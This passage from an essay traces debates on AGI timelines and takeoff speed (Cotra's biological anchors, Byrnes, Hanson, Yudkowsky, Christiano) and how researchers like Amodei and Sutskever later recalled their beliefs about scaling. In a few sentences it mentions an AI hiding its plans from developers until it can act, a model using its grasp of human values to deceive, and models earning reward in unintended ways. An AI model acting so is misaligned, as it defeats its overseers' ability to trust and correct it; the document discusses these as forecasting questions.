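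The estimate of the brain's speed is very uncertain, though. Carlsmith thought anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second was plausible, so a lifetime could take between 1/30 and 300 times GPT-3's compute.

Learning from little data can still take a lot of computation. A sample-efficient algorithm reduces the amount of experience needed, but not the computation per second of experience. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, yet learning Go alone took as much computation as a brain performs in five years.

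A child does not start from nothing either. Evolution produced the brain's design over hundreds of millions of years, and Cotra estimates that all animal nervous systems together performed about 10⁴¹ operations in that time. The human genome would fit into about 750 megabytes, so the design must be fairly compact, but finding a compact design can still take a great deal of computation.

### Why Cotra gave the lifetime estimate 5%

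Cotra wanted to forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She asked how much compute this would take with the algorithms of 2020 and a few years of work on them. Since nobody knew, she spread her probability over several comparisons with biology:

| What training would resemble | Probability |
|---|---|
| One person's learning from birth to adulthood | 5% |
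| Training a network about as powerful as the brain on tasks of seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Training a similar network with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Training a network about as powerful as the brain on tasks of hours or days | 30% |
| Training such a network on tasks of months or years | 15% |
| All of animal evolution | 10% |
| None of these would be enough | 10% |

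For the ordinary neural networks, her formula was

training compute = F × H × KP^α.

F is the number of operations per second of experience, and H is the horizon, roughly how many seconds of experience the learner needs before it can tell how well it did. A network with P parameters must see KP^α stretches of that length, with K and α estimated from existing systems. For the shortest horizons, the median was about 10³¹ operations. Cotra assumed a network doing 10¹⁶ operations a second, so this is 10¹⁵ seconds of experience, or a million human lifetimes. People hoped to gain that factor of a million in sample efficiency from a better algorithm.

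Cotra did not take the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ at face value. She raised the median to about 10²⁷, partly because babies may be born with expectations about faces, objects and language that a machine would have to acquire. She still gave the estimate only 5%, for three main reasons:

1. Existing systems needed far more examples than people do, and she knew of no plausible way to improve this dramatically within a few years.
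2. If so little compute were enough, some rich company should already have trained such a system, or at least be earning much more from AI.
3. The world economy would have to go from growing by about 3% a year to about 30% without passing through anything in between, and technology rarely advances like that.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Steven Byrnes (2021), who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, answered these points by assuming that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm nobody has yet understood. He did not fully endorse this assumption but wanted to see what followed from it. If the algorithm is fundamentally different from today's networks, we can't infer how much data it would need from how much they need. Companies also can't invest in an algorithm that doesn't exist yet.

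Byrnes also thought that a computer might need less computation than the brain. For example, thirty neurons wired in a ring can produce a steady rhythm. Simulating them takes many operations, but a programmer can produce the same rhythm with a sine function in one line of code. Given his assumption, he thought there was at least a 25% chance that training would cost less than $10 million, a situation he called a massive hardware overhang.

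Byrnes is right that a market can't price in an idea that nobody has had. But Cotra was asking what the algorithms of 2020 could do, so her 5% was not an estimate of the probability that a much better algorithm exists. Her second reason is a good argument against the claim that existing methods were nearly sufficient, but it does little to rule out a future discovery.

### How the report has fared

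Cotra's median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, considers this no longer plausible, though he credits her with foreseeing that AI would improve largely through bigger data centres. Her worst error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, and she assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Epoch AI later estimated that algorithms improved by a factor of 3.0 a year.

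Real compute grew 3.6-fold a year, which combined with algorithmic progress made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year. Cotra's assumptions had implied that effective compute would grow only 3.6-fold a year. Growing it by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at her rate and 12 at the faster one. Her choice of biological comparisons mattered much less. Alexander finds that the forecast barely changes if it uses only a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days.

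The same growth rate gives a rough test of the lifetime estimate. Growing 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3 in 2020, training runs would have reached the equivalent of 10²⁷ operations with 2020 algorithms in late 2023. GPT-4 existed by then, but no AI had transformed the economy, so Cotra was probably right to doubt that 2020 methods could turn a thousand lifetimes' worth of compute into transformative AI. This test doesn't apply to Byrnes's unknown algorithm either.

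David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's, found another weakness, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra had estimated how far machines fall short of brains partly by comparing human-made devices with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given almost the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they are little help in judging how good the algorithms of 2020 were.

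### One team or a whole industry

The argument over who would build AGI is older than modern deep learning. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated it on a blog. MIRI later published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), "foom" being their word for a very sudden takeoff.

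Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, as Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). He thought a capable AI would need a lot of knowledge about each field and special-purpose parts from many companies, so no single team could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could matter more than that knowledge and those parts. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have been to the Moon. He also expected that an AI able to improve its own design would get better at making further improvements.

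Yudkowsky examined this feedback more carefully in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), using the comparison of a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that each improvement enables the AI to find k more. If k is below 1, one improvement leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k).

With k = 0.5 the total is 2, with k = 0.9 it is 10, and in both cases the process dies out. If k is 1 or more, it continues until something else stops it. Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that the returns on better brains had not been shrinking, but this is only indirect evidence about what an AI would gain by rewriting itself. The argument applies to any AI that can do AI research, whether it learned from a little data or a lot.

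In October 2017, Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* counted DeepMind's new Go program as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson's view implied that accumulated human knowledge would keep an AI from improving too fast, but AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. A single laboratory had built it with one fairly simple network. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to being far stronger than any human, even without an AI that improved itself.

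Hanson replied that programmers already had many simple tools with superhuman performance, such as sorting and linear regression. In his view, AlphaGo Zero added one more, but a system as broad as the world economy would still need a complicated combination of many tools. He thought human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

Yudkowsky's reading also understated the computing power behind AlphaGo Zero. He noted that it used four of Google's specialised chips, but those were for playing, and learning to play took far more, so another small team could not simply have copied the result. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and he thought a general AI would need abilities that AlphaGo Zero lacked.

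The language models that followed fit neither side's expectations well. One basic design now handles writing, programming and mathematics, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's single architecture than to Hanson's collection of specialised parts. But the models learned from the knowledge people had accumulated in writing, which AlphaGo Zero did without. They also needed a large industry, and so far frontier AI has come from a few very rich companies rather than a small team with a clever idea. OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in 2026 would have paid for about 8,000 lifetimes of training at the 2020 price.

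### Gradual or sudden

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, made the best-known case against a sudden jump. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some period of four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. The argument runs roughly as follows:

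1. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself.
2. Somebody will therefore build a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI first.
3. That version would already have enormous economic and military effects.
4. The world will therefore change dramatically before extremely powerful AI arrives.

Chimpanzees seem to be a counterexample, since they are slightly worse versions of humans and have almost no effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution had not been trying to make chimpanzees useful. Companies do try to make AI useful, so they should find uses for the weaker versions.

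Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to this argument after GPT-3. Yudkowsky disputed the third step, because a system with 95% of the necessary ideas may have much less than 95% of the effect. For example, an AI that can hide most of its plans from its developers has a reason to wait to act until it can hide all of them. He also expected laws and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, so growth would stay near its usual rate until something drastic happened.

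They tested their intuitions on Go in another conversation that September, which Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points stronger than the best of 2012, equal to 16 years of progress at that rate in five years. After allowing for faster hardware and inflated ratings, he gave a best guess that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of the trend, up from his earlier estimate of about five or six. He attributed this to how little anyone had previously invested in Go, and didn't expect such a jump in a field with a lot of money at stake. But he agreed that if AI's ability to improve AI developed the way AlphaZero had, takeoff would be extremely fast.

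Yudkowsky framed the disagreement as whether AGI is more like an innovation or like a performance measure for a whole industry. An algorithm that learns from little data would be an innovation, and a developer who had it might face almost no competition from developers who lacked it. Scaling looks like an industry, where many companies spend more each year and get somewhat better models. The years from GPT-2 to GPT-6 fit Christiano's description much better, because each model had weaker predecessors that people could use.

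The economic part of Christiano's forecast remains untested. By late 2026, world output had not come close to growing by 19% a year, even though Brockman had declared that the AGI era had begun. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if AI far beyond human ability arrived soon, before growth had risen much, while Christiano's would gain support if growth accelerated for several years first.

### A sudden takeoff from scaling

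A takeoff can also be sudden without the discovery of a missing algorithm. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of takeoff as the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. A new insight could make improvement easy. Under scaling, improvement may stay hard or get harder, but AI systems could contribute enough effort to speed up progress anyway.

A larger training run could even increase this effect. Suppose AGI took 10³¹ operations to train, Cotra's median for short tasks, and the training run lasted 140 days. If each copy needed 10¹⁶ operations a second, the same computer could then run about 80 million copies at human speed. The computer in the lifetime calculation could run only 80. Its owner could rent more machines, but a laboratory that had done the larger training run would already have enough to run tens of millions of copies.

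Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy built this feedback into Cotra's framework. According to Alexander, it moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive work to being able to do all of it. That is sudden compared with earlier technologies, and the argument doesn't require AI to learn from little data.

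By late 2026 there was some evidence that the feedback had begun, since OpenAI credited AI with a small part of its recent progress in pretraining. We can't tell from this whether k is above or below 1.

### The expectation of a cheap algorithm in 2025

In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), Byrnes fully adopted the view he had earlier only explored. He expects someone to discover a fairly simple learning algorithm resembling the one in the human cortex, and doubts that language models will ever lead to superintelligence. He guesses that human-level AGI could be trained from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022.

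Byrnes expects very fast progress once the new kind of AI does anything impressive. Reaching superintelligence might then take 30 person-years of research or less, and two calendar years at most. *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, puts the research needed to cross a similar gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes explains the difference by how each system learns. Language models become useful early by imitating people, but then have to get past human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, much as AlphaZero did, so it would look useless for a long time. Once it reached human level, little would prevent it from going further.

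The comparison with AlphaZero is better evidence for rapid progress than for low compute requirements, because AlphaZero passed the best human players quickly but learned on thousands of specialised chips. Byrnes bases his low compute estimate mainly on his views about what the brain computes, and admits that nobody knows how the cortex works. His strongest evidence is that people learn from one lifetime of experience on 20 watts. This shows that such learning is possible, but not that researchers will soon find a way to do it on a computer with little compute.

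Byrnes considered the objection that somebody would already have found such an algorithm. He answered with the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize. He suggested that the proof might be hard to find even if it turned out to be simple. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. His point that simple ideas can be hard to find still stands, but AI's success in mathematics counts against his expectation that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like a code editor. If a brain-like algorithm exists, language models may find it. Byrnes had already said that he would not much care who found it, because the dangers afterwards would be the same.

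As of 2026 no such algorithm has appeared. Alexander notes that Yudkowsky, too, had expected a new paradigm to upset Cotra's forecast, and that the models invented in 2024 that reason at length hardly count as one. Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come well before the 2050s, because either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better. Deep learning succeeded early, so he looks right about the date and, so far, wrong about the new paradigm.

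### Warnings and dates

People who think AGI requires an undiscovered algorithm have little reason to trust extrapolated dates. A graph of computing power can show when hardware will be sufficient, but not when somebody will discover the algorithm. Byrnes gave 5 to 25 years and added that nobody really knows. Scaling makes extrapolation more useful, because spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress can all be measured. But extrapolation is still unreliable. In Cotra's report, one badly estimated growth rate pushed the date back by about 20 years.

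The public might also get less warning of AGI that needs little data. If Byrnes is right, the last systems before superintelligence may be little-known research projects that do less than existing chatbots. Companies would have no reason to sell them, because they wouldn't need revenue to pay for a small training run, and their engineers' time would be better spent improving the next version. Under scaling, companies need customers or investors to pay for each larger model, so the public sees many weaker systems first.

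The public got several years of such warnings. GPT-3 was available in 2020, and ChatGPT made the technology famous in 2022. This supports the expectation that scaling would give people warning, but it doesn't settle the dispute over how they would respond. Christiano wrote that everyone would probably be "freaking out" before very powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky pointed to the Covid pandemic, in which he thought governments had moved slowly despite an obvious emergency. A warning is useful only if people respond to it well, and a company racing to train the next model may respond by going faster.

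### Chips as a point of control

Byrnes estimates that once his algorithm is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train superintelligence. Governments could not find these groups by watching large data centres, so they would have to control the spread of the algorithm, perhaps by restricting research that a few people can do on ordinary computers and post online. He considers such regulation so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing.

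AI that depends on scaling is much easier for governments to monitor, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and a large data centre is hard to hide. The United States began restricting exports of such chips to China in October 2022, which would do little to prevent AGI if a gaming card were enough to train it. MIRI's leaders had long worried about a small group with the right algorithm, but in 2025 Clark described in *Import AI 421* a paper by MIRI researchers on the technical tools needed to slow or stop AI progress, including ways of tracking chips and monitoring their use.

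Even under scaling, this control weakens over time. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a result that takes 10²⁷ operations today will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years, which is Cotra's estimate of the computation in one human lifetime. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore have to fall every year to keep the same systems out of reach. The hardware overhang may still develop this way, through many small improvements instead of one discovery. Governments would then have had years to prepare, but they would not have that time if an algorithm that needs little compute appeared tomorrow.

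### What the machine knows about people

An agent that becomes intelligent by competing in a simulation, with little human data, has no particular reason to learn what people value, so its designers would have to specify those values in the reward.

Getting an advanced system to do what people wanted looked very hard. Taylor and colleagues (2016), a group at MIRI, imagined asking such a system to plan a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. People would approve of a plan to rent computers and search through possible treatments, but would object to one that filled the world with robotic laboratories and damaged the biosphere. The difficulty was stating "without doing anything drastic" precisely enough for a machine to follow. In the same year, Christiano also saw no way to make reinforcement learning carry out human wishes rather than maximise a reward that a computer can easily calculate.

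Training on human text made much of this easier. A current language model can explain what is wrong with the robotic laboratories without its designers having to define "drastic", because people have written a great deal about what they want and fear. This is one of the clearest differences between what people expected from game-playing agents and what scaling produced.

A system can understand human values well without acting on them, and can use that understanding to deceive people. Laboratories have also added a great deal of reinforcement learning since 2024, which brings back part of the earlier problem because a model can again earn reward by doing something its designers did not intend. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to be much worse in this respect than language models, though nobody can test this without building one. Such an AI would learn from people only as one person learns from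 another, and would not start out by imitating them.

### Which safety research would help

If AGI depends on an undiscovered algorithm, we may learn little about it from experiments on today's systems. Some researchers at MIRI thought safe AGI would probably require a much deeper understanding of intelligence than anyone had, so they worked on theory. Byrnes studies the brain for a similar reason. He wants safety methods ready while brain-like AI is still obscure, because he expects no useful period of testing between the first impressive system and superintelligence.

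In November 2016, Christiano argued that research on AI alignment (getting AI to do what people want) should instead focus most on "prosaic AGI", a system built from known methods without any new insight into how intelligence works. He thought there was a reasonable chance, more than 10%, that people would build one, and that this was enough to justify the priority. Even though he took scaling more seriously than most, he felt he had to defend prosaic AGI as a possibility, and he did not present it as the most likely outcome.

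Christiano's case for starting early held even if the design of AGI was uncertain. Suppose the most likely architecture has a probability of 20%. Researchers who knew the right architecture in advance could at best work five times as fast as those who bet on the most likely one, since that bet is right one time in five. Starting early could easily be worth more than waiting for the details. He also expected AGI built from new ideas to share many techniques with existing systems, so the work would not be wasted if scaling failed.

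The bet was right in that the most capable systems of 2026 descend from methods safety researchers could already study in 2020. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance now expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. He is one of the few preparing for something else. If he is right, most of the field will have studied the wrong kind of machine and, by his forecast, will have two years or less to catch up.

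## What participants later said they had believed

If Byrnes is right that nearly everyone working on AI safety now expects language models to lead to superintelligence, many of them must have changed their minds since 2017. Few left a dated record of when they did. Interviews can supply some of what is missing, because people remember conversations and private doubts that nobody wrote down. But anyone interviewed since GPT-3 already knew how well scaling had worked, and knowing the outcome changes how people remember their expectations.

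### Remembering a forecast after the result

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Each of four other groups read the same account with a different one of those outcomes added as the true one.

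People who had not read an outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. It made little difference whether the outcome they read was true. Reading that the Gurkhas had won, which they had not, raised the probability of a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated the probability they would have given it.

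People also misremember forecasts they really made. *Postdiction* recounts that people later overestimated how well they had predicted the results of President Nixon's visit to China. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memory of their expectations shifted towards the outcome they had been shown, but they rated that outcome as less foreseeable than they had before learning it. Someone can therefore exaggerate their own foresight while sincerely believing that hardly anyone could have predicted the outcome.

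The wording of a question also affects what people say they had believed. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people first judged an outcome under hindsight instructions and gave it an average probability of 59%. When they were then asked to judge it as they would have before the event, the average fell to 49%. Interviewers rarely ask in the second way. For example, Patel opened *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* in August 2023 by calling Dario Amodei one of the very few people who had seen scaling coming for years.

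### Amodei's memo

Amodei led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he still held the hypothesis he had held in 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Its message, as he remembers it, was that clever new techniques matter little and only a few things matter much:

1. the amount of compute
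2. the amount of data
3. the quality of the data, which must cover a broad range
4. the length of training
5. a goal for training that still works at enormous scale, such as predicting text or earning rewards in reinforcement learning

The sixth and seventh concerned numerical stability, which means keeping the numbers inside a large network from getting out of control during training.

This comes close to the fourth claim, that scale is the main way to reach AGI. But the fifth item allows for either text or games, and Amodei says the memo was not about language models in particular, so someone could have agreed with all seven items and spent the whole budget on training AI to play Dota.

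Amodei dates the memo to 2017 but also says that GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. AlphaGo Zero, Baidu's measurements, Karpathy's email suggesting that compute might be sufficient for AGI, and OpenAI's own article on the growth of compute all date from between mid-2017 and mid-2018. If Amodei wrote the memo before them, it would be a remarkable forecast. If he wrote it afterwards, it would be a good summary of what several people around him had begun to think.

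He may have seen early results from GPT-1 inside OpenAI before its release, or he may be thinking of an earlier language model by Alec Radford, which OpenAI published in April 2017. That model had learned to recognise whether a product review was positive. He also said that Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" came "a couple years later". It appeared in March 2019, which fits 2017 better than 2018.

There is some indirect evidence for the memo. Patel used the phrase "big blobs of compute" in the first question of his August 2023 interview, so Amodei did not invent it for the later one. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile based on more than two dozen interviews, reports that he wrote long documents at OpenAI, which inspired some colleagues and struck others as heavy-handed. Its example is a different memo, about companies that serve the market and companies that serve the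 public. A dated copy of the "Big Blob" memo would show when he wrote it and how confident he was.

### When was he convinced?

Amodei has given several dates for his change of mind. *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) describes GPT-2 as the decisive moment. He also told Fortune (2023) about a group at OpenAI whose belief in scaling grew strong around the time of GPT-2 or later. A year later, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he gave Fridman a much earlier date.

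| Interview | When Amodei became convinced | What convinced him |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, August 2023 | Gradually, 2014 to 2017 | Speech recognition, Dota and robotics, then GPT-1 |
| Midha, September 2023 | 2019 | GPT-2 translating into French after five examples |
| Fortune, September 2023 | After GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Work on both models |
| Fridman, late 2024 | Between 2014 and 2017 | Speech recognition, then GPT-1 |
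| Patel, February 2026 | Had the hypothesis in 2017, but gave it even odds in 2019 | "When I first saw the scaling" |

These accounts are mostly consistent if his confidence grew over several years. He could have noticed a pattern in speech recognition, turned it into a general hypothesis by 2017 or 2018, and become confident enough to act on it after GPT-2. The accounts don't fit the simpler story that he knew by 2017.

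Amodei says that he thought the scaling idea "much more likely than anyone thinks", with perhaps a 50% chance of being right. That figure is the most useful detail, because the head of a company that spends billions on scaling has little to gain from recalling doubts about it. If hindsight has raised the figure as much as it raised the odds of a British victory in Fischhoff's experiment, his estimate at the time was nearer 30%, which would still have been a strong reason to try.

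OpenAI then acted on the idea by giving Amodei 50 to 60% of the company's compute for GPT-3, according to Big Technology. This is much better evidence of belief than any interview, but it came after GPT-2, so it doesn't show what people believed in 2017.

### What he said in 2017

Two records from July 2017 help. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blog post from 4 July, summarises his views after a talk with him. According to the post, he thought AGI might take a long time, perhaps because it needs far more computing power or many new breakthroughs, or might come soon, perhaps because it needs only extensions of existing methods "and a lot of scaling". The risk would be much higher if it came soon. The writer calls this a rough summary, so the wording may not be Amodei's. Even so, he was probably taking the fourth claim seriously by then, as one possibility among several.

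Later that month, Wiblin (2017) published *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, a long interview in which Amodei did not present a scaling hypothesis. Amodei said OpenAI focused on reinforcement learning across many environments because no other approach came close to capturing how intelligent agents pursue goals over years. He also imagined neural networks guiding a system that reasons by formal logic, an idea that resembles GPT-3 less than it resembles what Marcus recommended six months later. Wiblin asked mainly about safety and careers, so the omission is only weak evidence about what Amodei thought.

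One remark in that interview supports the third item of the memo. Amodei said that a speech recogniser trained on 10,000 hours of American speech did terribly with British or Indian accents, but began to generalise better when the training data was varied enough. He already believed that breadth mattered, though he was talking about accents, not all the text on the internet.

Of his years at Baidu, Amodei told Fridman that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days". But the Deep Speech 2 paper, which he wrote with many colleagues in December 2015, reports that the errors of Baidu's speech recogniser fell by about 40% for every tenfold increase in training data. At that rate, halving the errors takes about 23 times as much data. Greg Diamos, a member of the team who later worked on Baidu's 2017 measurements, told Big Technology that this kind of regularity was the most significant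 discovery he had seen in his life. Amodei says that at first he assumed it was specific to speech.

OpenAI's public case for compute was still modest when GPT-1 appeared. The notes for *OpenAI*, a June 2018 Software Engineering Daily podcast with Amodei, say that models seem to improve with more compute and data, by amounts that vary between applications. They add that newer models might use more compute partly because they are less efficient.

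Amodei also says he misjudged what would come after GPT-3. In 2020 he thought the model had captured the essence of language, and wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would now be a better use of compute than more scaling. The GPT-3 paper, of which he was the senior author, supports his recollection, since it made the same proposal. He was also surprised that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs even though Python made up, by his estimate, at most 1% of the text OpenAI had collected.

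### Sutskever's three ages

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research, in which people tinkered and looked for interesting results. Then the scaling laws and GPT-3 arrived, "and suddenly everyone realized we should scale". He said companies liked scaling because a recipe that reliably improves with more compute is a much safer investment than research. He thought the age of scaling had lasted until about 2025 and that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers".

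Only a year earlier he had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling. The two statements describe the same decade in opposite ways, so neither is a reliable memory of what researchers believed at the time. "Everyone" is also too strong, because Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were already building larger language models before GPT-3, and the average machine-learning researcher's forecast for AGI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022.

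Sutskever's position has changed less than his labels for the period suggest. In early 2016 he ranked ideas above clusters of computers, and in 2017 he asked for far more computers while still listing the ideas that were missing. In 2025 he doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything, and thought the most fundamental problem was that models generalise much worse than people. He has fairly consistently held that AGI needs both scale and ideas, but has changed his mind about which was scarcer. His July 2017 plan, in which researchers would use big computers to find the missing algorithm, would fit well into his new age of research.

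His view did change in one important way between 2017, when he expected the algorithm to come from self-play, and 2020, when he was backing models trained on text. His emphasis has also tended to match what he needed at the time. In 2017 he was asking a donor for GPUs, and in 2025 he was running Safe Superintelligence, a young company that can't outspend Google on computers and so has to compete on ideas.

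Amodei remembers Sutskever telling him, just before OpenAI began, that "the models, they just want to learn". Amodei took this as confirmation that the pattern he had seen in speech recognition was general. The remark sounds like Sutskever's confident 2014 lecture, but Sutskever probably meant only that neural networks learn well. Within a few months of the conversation, he was writing to Musk that key ideas were missing.

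### People who say they were surprised

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told Patel in February 2024 that five or more years earlier he would have said AI might need another algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps one closer to how the brain works, to form abstract concepts. His recollection is credible because he and his colleagues had published much the same view in 2017. Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023, after leaving Google, that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Yudkowsky, a safety researcher, said that spring that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had expected the technology to become through scaling.

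Branwen admitted surprise much sooner. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes GPT-3's continued gains as a surprise to "most (including myself)". He wrote the essay the year GPT-3 came out, so his memory of what he had expected had less time to change.

Kevin Scott testified about the doubts at Microsoft under oath, which counts in his account's favor, though Microsoft was a defendant. According to AM 870 The Answer, Microsoft was looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research when it had these doubts, so it may have invested anyway because it feared falling behind.

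The blog New Savanna quotes a former computer-vision researcher at Oxford who had spent months designing networks with built-in assumptions about images. In early 2021 a simple system with far more pretraining compute beat them, and the researcher walked around a park in shock for an afternoon. By the end of the walk, the researcher had "the annoying zeal of a convert", and soon found the same lesson in a 1976 essay by Moravec, which was much easier to recognize as a prediction after it had come true.

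Admissions like these are more believable than claims of foresight because they usually make the speaker look worse. But they aren't free of bias. A dramatic change of mind makes a good story, and Hinton's surprise gave weight to the warnings about AI he was making at the time.

### Who gets interviewed

Books can draw on far more people than a podcast can. For *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao interviewed around 260 people and also used correspondence and internal documents. Interviewing many people helps when their memories are wrong in different ways, because a historian can compare their accounts. It helps much less with hindsight bias, which distorts most memories in the same direction, so the documents are the more important part of such a book.

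Interviewers also prefer people who turned out to be right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 researchers had expected scale to produce general intelligence, and journalists interviewed those 20 and 20 others. Half of the published recollections would then describe a belief that only 2% of the field had held. Amodei and Sutskever have given many long interviews about how they formed their views. Far fewer people ask the researchers who worked on capsule networks or the Sonic contest what they expected and why.

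Some of those researchers also had conviction and encouraging early results. If language models had stopped improving at GPT-2 and Vicarious had built AGI, interviewers would be asking Dileep George when he first realised that networks needed built-in assumptions about objects. Jack Clark, who left OpenAI with Amodei to found Anthropic, told Big Technology "how inevitable so much of it felt to people on the inside". People on failed projects may have felt the same but have less reason to mention it.

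Amodei told Patel that his obsession with scaling "may just have been random", and called his early results at Baidu almost beginner's luck. He was new to the field, had plenty of data and GPUs, and had been told simply to build the best speech recogniser he could. A young academic who needed to publish a clever new idea would have had much less reason to spend months making the same network bigger.
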